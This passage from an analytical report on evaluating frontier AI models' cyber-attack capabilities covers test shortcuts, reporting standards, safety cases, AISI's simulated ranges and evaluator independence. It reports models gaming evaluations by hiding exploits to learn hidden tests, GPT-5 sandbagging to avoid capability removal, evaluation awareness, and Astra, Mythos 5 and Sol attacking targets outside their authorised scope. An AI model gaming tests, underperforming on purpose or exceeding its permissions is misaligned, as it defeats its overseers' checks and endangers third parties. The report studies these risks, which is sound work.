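| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the task without cheating, and nobody knows whether that is true.

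The choice is even harder in cyber, because cheating may require the skill under test. In some of METR's tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On an ordinary programming task, an evaluator learns little from this about whether the model can write the program. On a cyber task, breaking into the scoring system may be better evidence of danger than solving the task as intended. Finding an answer file left in the wrong folder is much weaker evidence, although an evaluator might record both as cheating.

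Evaluators have handled shortcuts inconsistently. ExploitGym excludes successes that used the wrong flaw, Google counted two of Gemini 3 Pro's shortcuts as successes, and OpenAI repaired its cyber range and tested GPT-5.3-Codex again. Each choice can be reasonable, but a report needs to give the score with and without the shortcuts and describe them.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. It differs from refusing, which is open, and from giving up early, which is not necessarily strategic. At least one OpenAI model sandbagged before GPT-5.3-Codex did. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging to keep its capabilities from being removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal.

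Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 after making it understand that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove the capability or block the model's release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive, and in none without it, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. GPT-5.5 seemed to suspect a test of its alignment.

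GPT-5.5 might therefore have answered honestly because it recognised a test of its honesty, but there is some reason to doubt this. If the 52% and the 99.6% cover the same samples, the model got at least 99% right even when its reasoning showed no sign that it recognised the test. Even if all the errors (0.4% of samples) fell in the remaining 48%, they would make up less than 1% of that group. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, so checking the reasoning for such signs may become less useful.

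A report that gave only the accuracy would have been more reassuring than the evidence justified. A comparable report on a cyber test would also state how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and whether its success rate differed in those runs.

### What STREAM asks for

Biology and chemistry have a more complete reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, produced in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as the separate questions about human and automatic grading.

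Under STREAM, a report should explain the threat behind each test and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability. It should also include an example question and answer, state the number of questions and the uncertainty in the score, and describe how the testers elicited the model's performance. The report should compare the model with human experts or explain why it doesn't.

The last group of criteria covers how the developer reached its conclusion. The report should state what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer committed to this before testing. It should also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements. A company under commercial pressure would probably find these details the most uncomfortable to publish.

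If some details are too sensitive to publish, a developer can give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish the body's statement about them. This seems a sensible compromise, although readers then have to trust that body.

STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test in perfect detail. Outsiders could at least see from the report that the test was useless.

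*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. The reporting on individual tests met far fewer. For any single test, the Gemini report met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria, including those it met only partly.

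No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of the elicitation or specific conditions that would falsify its conclusions. Without an example question, readers can't tell whether a private test of "bioweapons knowledge" requires planning or only recalling facts. Without full details of the elicitation, they can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the test was set up poorly.

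Small omissions can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no improvement. It had used an easier version of the test, in which the model chooses one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When they later ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but not how much the format might affect the scores.

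All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the standard they used to judge the companies. The reports predated STREAM, and the companies had a chance to dispute the marks. The study is best read as a list of what was missing in spring 2025, because developers may have improved since then.

### No equivalent standard for cyber

A search found no equivalent of STREAM for cyber evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending STREAM to cyber would be relatively straightforward. Much of it would transfer unchanged, but a cyber version would need to cover which defences were on, how many attempts the model had, how the evaluators scored shortcuts and what the token budget was, because a score may still be rising when the tokens run out.

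Several related standards do not fill this gap. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, includes a minimal standard that covers cyber, but that standard applies to safeguards against widely available jailbreaks, not to reports on what a model can do. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short format for reporting AI evaluations of any kind, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, ISED, gives similarly general advice. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format for reports required by California, New York and EU rules, but it covers safeguards and remaining risks when companies use their own models.

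### The argument from inability

A report can disclose every detail of a test without explaining why the result shows that the model is safe. A safety case gives that explanation by breaking a broad claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for offensive cyber based on an inability argument, which is that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards.

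The template starts with a risk model, which combines a type of attacker, a means of attack and a target. In the main example, a model helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, practical exercises that should predict the real ability.

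| Step | What the developer has to show | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | These are the easiest ways for the model to cause unacceptable harm | Attack methods that governments keep secret |
| Proxy task | A model that could give this help would score at least as well as an apprentice on two sets of hacking puzzles | Commercial pressure to choose tasks the model does badly on |
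| Test setting | The test drew out the model's best relevant performance | Weak elicitation, sandbagging, or attackers with better private data |
| Result | The model scored below the apprentice | Mistakes in running or interpreting the test |

Goemans and colleagues call the problems in the last column "defeaters" and recommend listing them openly. This makes it easier to see where critics disagree. For example, someone who accepts the score but thinks the puzzles were unrealistic is disputing the proxy task, and testing with a larger token budget wouldn't resolve that objection.

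The argument depends on every step. If a developer were 90% confident in each of the four independent steps, it could be only 66% confident in the whole argument. This wouldn't mean a 34% chance that the model was dangerous, because a model can be harmless even when the argument for its safety fails. The template treats its claims as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that adding probabilities might make it more accurate.

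To guard against sandbagging, the template recommends fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further on examples of successful attempts. This should make it hard for a model to keep hiding an ability, but the method can still fail if the examples are poor. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Apollo's results on GPT-5 make this part of the template more important than it was then.

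The template has a separate branch for novel attacks, which developers can't test for because nobody has thought of them yet. The developer instead promises to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might occur before anyone could respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

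A developer can no longer use the inability argument once its model passes the proxy tasks, even though passing them doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. OpenAI reached this position with GPT-5.3-Codex.

If a model passes the tasks, a developer can make them harder, but failing the harder tasks supports the claim that the model is below the threshold only if the original tasks were easier than the real attack. If the original tasks were a fair substitute for helping a novice, a model that passes them can help a novice, even if it fails harder ones. Failing the harder tasks might only show that the model can't help an expert.

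Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest route to serious harm because a model that can't manage it probably can't manage the harder ones either. If the model can manage it, the developer has to consider the harder routes separately, including combinations of attackers and targets that the developer could otherwise have ignored.

The other option is to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, which requires evidence about filters, monitoring and jailbreaks. OpenAI made this argument when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. Google's framework requires a safety case once a model has reached its critical level, when developers can no longer argue that the model is incapable of the harm. So the 2024 template is most useful for models well below a threshold, where developers need the least persuading that a release is safe.

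The template also assumes that a person is using the model to attack someone. Goemans and colleagues left autonomous attacks for future research, calling such capabilities speculative. After the Hugging Face incident, a cyber safety case that covered only human attackers would be seriously incomplete.

### A system card against a checklist

This checklist combines items from OpenAI's guidance, STREAM and the safety case template. The marks show whether the cyber section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes each item. "Partly" covers both small and large omissions. OpenAI published the card almost four months before its guidance, so an omission doesn't mean that OpenAI broke a promise.

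| What the report should contain | Basis | Mark | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger each test relates to | STREAM, safety case | Yes | Three skills from past incidents, each with its own test |
| The kind of claim | OpenAI | Yes | High capability that OpenAI cannot rule out, without definitive evidence of it |
| Results that would rule the capability in or out | STREAM | Partly | Passing all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient", but the text gives no cutoffs |
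| An example task and answer | STREAM | Partly | Descriptions of range scenarios and some solutions, but no complete task |
| Number of tasks and scoring rules | STREAM | Partly | All of OpenAI's scoring rules, but no number of hacking puzzles or Irregular challenges |
| Model version and active safeguards | STREAM, OpenAI | Partly | A "near-final" version for Irregular, but no account of which safeguards were on in OpenAI's tests |
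| Harness and elicitation | STREAM, OpenAI, safety case | Partly | Good detail for Irregular's tests, less for OpenAI's |
| Budget | OpenAI | Partly | Irregular's limit of 1,000 turns, but no token, time or cost figures for OpenAI's tests |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | STREAM | Partly | Runs for OpenAI's tests, but no confidence intervals |
| A human baseline, or a reason for having none | STREAM | No | Only comparisons with older models |
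| Checks for shortcuts | OpenAI | Yes | Two unintended routes, the repairs and the results afterwards |
| Checks for contamination | OpenAI | No | None for the public puzzles or CVE-Bench |
| Refusals | OpenAI | Unclear | A rate below 4% for "all of our other evals", in the biology section, which may not include cyber |
| Checks for sandbagging | OpenAI, safety case | Partly | Apollo's tests in a separate section, but none on cyber tasks |
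| Limits of each test | OpenAI | Yes | A clear list for all three |
| Evidence that would overturn the conclusion | STREAM | No | None stated |
| Time for interpretation, and disagreements | STREAM | No | Neither |

The card fully meets four of the 17 items and at least partly meets 12. OpenAI is most open about the limits of its tests and the model's shortcuts, even though both make its evaluation look less reliable.

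The biology section of the same card shows that OpenAI could have reported more. For one test, it lists 52 laboratory protocols, three questions for each and 12 human experts. It states that another test is free of contamination because nobody has published the questions. Human baselines may be harder to obtain for a long simulated attack than for a written question, but STREAM allows a developer to report that difficulty.

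A published score can be hard to interpret without the number of puzzles used in the test. The trade press reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6% on the hacking puzzles. If there were 50 puzzles, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, treating them as a random sample of similar puzzles. With 500, it would be under four points. Readers who don't know how many there were can't tell whether a five-point gap between two models could be due to chance.

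The importance of each gap depends on the verdict. Contamination and shortcuts can make a model look too capable, so they matter most when a developer places it above a threshold and restricts defenders' access. If the developer places the model below the threshold, refusals, sandbagging and weak elicitation matter most. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so poor elicitation could hardly have made that decision less safe. Leaving out evidence about elicitation would be much more serious in a report on GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had placed below High two months earlier.

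The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes Beam's performance on 50 of Irregular's hacking challenges as "competent but clearly bounded". It cautions that success on isolated challenges is not sufficient evidence of real-world danger. That is a good reason not to read too much into a pass, but the conclusion that a model's abilities are bounded depends on its failures. To support that conclusion, a report has to show that the model would still have failed with a better harness, a larger budget or more attempts.

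The most important omission from the GPT-5.3-Codex report is the cutoff scores. OpenAI could have published them, the number of puzzles and the token limits in a few lines without giving attackers an answer they could use. If OpenAI considered any of these details sensitive, it could have shown them to a government institute and published the institute's statement, as STREAM recommends.

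## What have outside evaluators found, and does it match the developers' claims?

Outside evaluators have largely confirmed that frontier models became much better at cyberattack during 2026. Their clearest disagreement with developers is about how the models behave. OpenAI says Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within the limits of a task, but the UK's AISI found it more likely to attack targets it hadn't been told to attack. Most of the detailed outside results come from AISI, and only a few address a developer's threshold directly.

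### AISI's undefended network

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

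AISI also uses 95 shorter tasks that each test a narrower skill. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates on the expert-level tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, adds later results on The Last Ones.

| Model | Expert-level tasks | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | Not reported |
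| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in May |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Not reported | 6 of 10 |

These numbers are too rough to rank the leading models. AISI's April post gave Mythos Preview a different score, 73% on expert-level tasks, so the tasks or the scoring probably differed. The gap between its two scores is larger than GPT-5.5's lead. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. The rise from three successes to six could also easily be chance (p = 0.37 on an exact test).

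Another range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview had improved. That version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

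AISI points out that a later version of the same model can be significantly more capable, so a developer's rating may be out of date even if the model's name is unchanged.

The Last Ones range has no active defenders and few of the protective tools a company would normally use. A model starts with access to the network and is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Meta's first cyber threshold and the part of OpenAI's High definition about whole attacks both require a protected target, so the range tests a related skill rather than the thresholds themselves.

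The results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a clear advance on Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos within weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics made the same comparison using other benchmarks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says AISI saw a broader trend, in which cyber skills appear as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If that is right, developers have to test models for hacking ability even if they never train them for it.

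### How fast are solvable tasks getting longer?

AISI measures this trend with a time horizon like METR's, but for cyber tasks and at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For example, it estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. The first rate implies nearly threefold growth in a year and the second nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

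The estimates have several weaknesses. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than the 100 million it allows on its ranges. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do, although using the same limit for every model makes the trend more meaningful.

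Two checks suggest that the trend before Mythos Preview was real. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. METR chose different tasks, so a mistake in AISI's cyber tasks can't explain the close match.

A doubling time shows how quickly an old test result becomes unreliable, though not whether a model has crossed a threshold. At 4.7 months, the horizon grows about 2.4-fold between two assessments six months apart. Google's alert thresholds have to leave enough warning between assessments, so a margin that was adequate when the doubling time was eight months may now be too small.

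### A hardened network without a planted route

The outside result closest to OpenAI's Critical threshold appeared on 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company with separate corporate, management and research networks. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike the designers of most earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

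Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, both gained administrative control of the research network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
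| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that an unrelated fault cut short | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results are much more consistent than those on The Last Ones. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were below 76%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row.

Zero Energy tests most of what OpenAI's Critical definition requires for novel attacks on hardened targets. The models received only an objective, and AISI saw them form ideas, design experiments and build their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

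The evidence that the models carried out the attack from start to finish is weaker. A setup mistake placed them further inside the network than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. A real attacker would have to get that far first. AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately.

It is also debatable whether the target was fully hardened. Its machines had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had to turn off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The median attack by GPT-6 Astra lasted almost two days, which would have given an alert security team time to notice. Unlike most company networks, the target network was also small and had no cloud services.

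The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. A model can therefore be very dangerous even if it cannot compromise organisations that are "hardened" in the strictest sense.

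Zero Energy supports OpenAI's decision to rate Astra above Sol. AISI didn't design the range to distinguish High from Critical capability, yet its results separate the two models in the same way as OpenAI's ratings. The results don't show that Sol could never succeed, since a better harness or a larger budget might have helped.

The result came three months after OpenAI released Astra, too late to inform the release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. So even outside evaluators with no product to sell can underestimate a model. AISI describes the results as a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

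### Tests by companies and researchers

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides evidence on the other route to Critical, through zero-day exploits. It describes attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again without planted flaws. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges (Sol's was 14%) and 30% on medium ones (Sol's was 15%). Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite.

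Astra also did far better on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. It solved nine of ten challenges at least once, while Sol solved six and GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February. Astra's average success rate was 59%.

However, Astra succeeded only 52% of the time on Irregular's shorter tests of evading detection, compared with 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular may have changed the tasks, but these scores don't show that models have become better at hiding. Zero Energy had no security team to hide from, so neither AISI's result nor Irregular's shows that Astra could take over a network that people were actively watching.

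The academic tests described earlier, AgentCyberRange and ExploitGym, can't confirm Astra's Critical rating, because the researchers' published runs cover only older models.

### What US government evaluators have found

CAISI, the US government's testing body, had been testing OpenAI's models for cyber capability for more than a year by September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The public knows much less about CAISI's results than about AISI's, and OpenAI gave few details of CAISI's work with GPT-5.3-Codex.

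OpenAI gave more detail about a different kind of test, in which CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. By combining them with a way of misleading the AI, CAISI's experts could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI's own security assessment had therefore missed something important. But the test measured how well people could attack an AI product, not how well the AI could attack other systems, so it has little bearing on a capability threshold.

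A search found one cyber capability assessment from 2026 that CAISI took part in and a government body published itself. In that assessment, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI reports that the model trailed the leading American closed models.

AISI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed similarly to closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The gap matters because a developer can restrict its own model after it crosses a threshold, but can't stop others from releasing an equally capable model that anyone can download.

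If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of forecast because it doesn't know whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even so, the lag gives a rough idea of how much time defenders might have to prepare.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The tests above measure how capable a model is when someone directs it to attack. They can't show whether it would attack without instructions. Thresholds are also based on capability, but a tendency to attack unprompted is much more dangerous in a model that has crossed one.

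AISI discovered such a tendency by accident in July 2026, during a routine capability test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions that could have compromised real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers linked the actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 separate cases. According to OpenAI, AISI had told the models which simulated networks they could attack, but had also given them live internet access so they could download tools.

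AISI then built a safer test based on this kind of incident. The model works on a difficult cyber task after earlier attempts have failed, and appears to have been given internet access by accident. Everything outside the model is simulated, so the model can't harm real systems. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on. The published results include three figures for Astra that are easy to confuse.

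| Figure for Astra | What it counts | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 499 (12%) | Samples in which the model carried out attacks outside the task | No mention of whether it could use the internet |
| 2 of 500 (0.4%) | Samples with the same behaviour | A more explicit ban on using the internet |
| 29.2% | Runs in which the model completed a supply-chain attack | Probably the original, less explicit wording |

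The first two figures come from OpenAI's system card of 3 September. The third comes from AISI's report of 28 September, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It compares Astra with Sol, which completed an attack in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which completed none.

The 29.2% and the 12% must come from different sets of runs, since the stricter measure gives the higher number. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so it may have changed the test between the two sets. Press accounts don't give the number of runs behind the later figure. The percentages would fit 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol, but they would also fit larger samples.

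The explicit ban made a large difference, so many of Astra's attacks seem to have depended on ambiguity about what it was allowed to do. Astra often asked for permission, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But Astra sometimes went ahead after an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, including when it had recognised in its reasoning that no person had answered.

Two attacks in 500 may still be too many for a model with Critical capability. At that rate, 10,000 similar tasks would lead to about 40 attacks. The rate doesn't apply to everyday use, because ordinary tasks are far less likely than AISI's test to prompt an attack, and OpenAI's normal safeguards should block this behaviour.

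The test also doesn't show that Astra could complete these attacks in the real world. Other AI models simulated the results of its actions, so their output effectively determined whether each attack worked. Zero Energy is far better evidence of capability, because Astra had to defeat working software.

Astra may also have attacked because it had correctly inferred that the targets were fake. It often raised this possibility in its reasoning, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only in those cases, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would act against real systems. But a model's belief that its targets are fake is poor protection for real systems, because in earlier incidents models from other developers wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

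OpenAI bases its claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol on several other tests, including the one with forbidden targets described earlier. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may stay within one kind of boundary and cross another. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, concludes that OpenAI showed better behaviour in the settings OpenAI tested but did not show that Astra would reliably stay within limits everywhere. The system card includes AISI's results, but OpenAI's shorter safety overview, published the same day, repeats the claim about scope without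 mentioning them. A customer who read only the overview would not know that a government evaluator had found evidence against the claim.

### The claims beside the results

| Developer's claim | Evaluator | What it tested | Does the result agree? | Relation to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra is Critical | AISI | Taking over Zero Energy | Mostly, though nobody was defending the network | Directly addresses the route for novel attacks |
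| OpenAI: Astra is Critical | Irregular | Attacking real software and hardware | Partly. Astra found zero-days but did not defeat fully hardened targets | Directly addresses the zero-day route |
| OpenAI: Sol is High, not Critical | AISI | Taking over Zero Energy | Yes, under the test conditions | Addresses the Critical route for novel attacks, not the High threshold |
| OpenAI: High capability can't be ruled out for GPT-5.3-Codex | CAISI | Finding unknown bugs in real software | Consistent, but OpenAI published few details | Related skill |
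| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is much more capable than Opus 4.6 | AISI | The Last Ones | Yes, although GPT-5.5 soon did about as well | Related skill, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview's exploits work on fully hardened systems | AISI | Networks without active defences | Not tested | Related skill |
| OpenAI: Astra stays within scope better than Sol | AISI | Unrequested attacks in a simulation | No | A tendency, which the threshold does not measure |

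Most of the agreement between outside evaluators and developers is about claims that a model is powerful, which one convincing success can support. To support a claim that a model is below a threshold, evaluators need to see it fail many well-designed tests, and the only good example in the table is Sol's failures on Zero Energy. Outside checks would be most valuable for these claims, because a developer that rates a model too low may release it without the safeguards it needs.

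None of the results in the table measures uplift either. AISI did not test how much Astra could help a human attacker, so Zero Energy can't show whether the model would cross Amazon's or Microsoft's threshold.

### When agreement adds little

An outside evaluator that uses the developer's tests or harness may repeat the developer's mistakes. In the earlier invented example, a model that passed the developer's test had a 37% chance of being capable, and one that failed had a 2% chance. Suppose an outside evaluator then runs a second test of equal quality and gets the same result.

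| Relationship between the two tests | Chance of capability after two passes | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59% | 0.2% |
| Half shared, so the second test simply repeats the first result half the time | 45% | 1.3% |
| Fully shared, so the second test always repeats the first result | 37% | 2% |

A second evaluator that always repeats the developer's result adds nothing, however honest and skilled its staff are.

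Outside evaluators' process usually overlaps only partly with the developer's. OpenAI asks evaluators for a baseline in Codex and gives them specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models. When AISI looked for ways around GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used Codex to build its harness and tested with harmful requests that OpenAI had provided. If those requests left out an important kind of attack, both organisations could have missed it.

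Evaluators also learn from each other. AISI and Irregular researched token budgets together, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Irregular's tests. Three reports that reach the same conclusion may therefore be weaker evidence than three fully independent reports.

Some sharing is still worthwhile, because an outsider that doesn't know how to use a model well may underestimate it. Irregular, for example, might have found more if it had copied OpenAI's setup for Astra, including web access, but its result would have been less independent. An evaluator could avoid this choice by running one test that follows the developer's advice and another entirely of its own design, and publishing both scores.

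Evaluators are especially prone to missing the same failures when they test behaviour, because they tend to look for failures they have already seen. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face break-in, and Astra never attacked the forbidden targets. AISI based its test on supply-chain attacks that models had attempted in earlier incidents, and Astra attacked repeatedly during that test. If AISI had reused OpenAI's test, it would probably have reported no attacks either.

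## How independent are outside evaluators, and what access do they need?

An outside evaluator that designs its own tests can still depend on the developer for money, access to the model or permission to publish. These dependencies differ between government institutes, paid contractors, non-profits and academic groups.

### Who pays, and who can end the work?

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who picks the tests | Who may publish | Who can end the work |
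|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as AISI | Taxpayers | The institute | The institute, though some results appear first in system cards | The developer can refuse access before release, but can't easily prevent tests of the public version |
| Contractor, such as Irregular | Normally the developer | Irregular designs most of its challenges itself | Irregular and the developer have both published results | The developer, as the customer |
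| Non-profit, such as METR | The non-profit itself, in pilots that Anthropic was discussing in October 2026 | The non-profit, within an agreed scope | The non-profit, with some redactions | The developer, by withdrawing access |
| Academic group, such as the ExploitGym team | Universities and outside funders, sometimes including developers | The researchers | The researchers | The developer can withdraw special access |

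Parts of this table are inferences, because few of the agreements are public. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators generally work under confidential contracts, negotiated case by case. Irregular says that leading developers use its testing platform, but it doesn't say on what terms. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* covers how the institute chooses and runs its tests, but not what its agreements with developers allow.

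An outside evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other industries, a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%. That would be hard, because METR counted only twelve developers with published safety policies in late 2025.

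An evaluator's other business with a developer can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, and funds its work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

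A non-profit that pays its own costs avoids these problems, but it still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and the developer might not invite it back after a harsh report. AISI runs the same risk, but it can use sensitive government information about attackers to decide what to test, which private evaluators generally can't do.

Academic groups have the most freedom to choose their tests and publish the results, but they usually have the least access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. The ExploitGym team had more, since it tested models with their safeguards removed, but it also had Anthropic's support.

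### What a cyber evaluation requires

To find out what a model can do, an evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse. AISI asks developers for a model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to switch off other safeguards. An evaluator with only the ordinary version of Astra, which rarely completes requests for exploits, would mostly measure OpenAI's safeguards.

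The evaluator also needs to see the model's written reasoning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this access can help evaluators tell a real capability limit from a refusal or apparent underperformance. If the evaluator suspects sandbagging, it may also need to fine-tune the model.

Time is often what outside evaluators lack most. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. By AISI's estimates, that is enough time to run automated tests, but not to check and report the results properly. Manual work to draw out a model's best performance takes one to two weeks, and a full exercise with outside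 experts can take several weeks.

Testing long attacks also requires a lot of computing power at once. Twelve attempts by Astra on the Zero Energy range, at the median of 42.6 hours each, would take about three weeks if AISI ran them one after another. An evaluator can run them in parallel only if the developer allows that much simultaneous use of the model.

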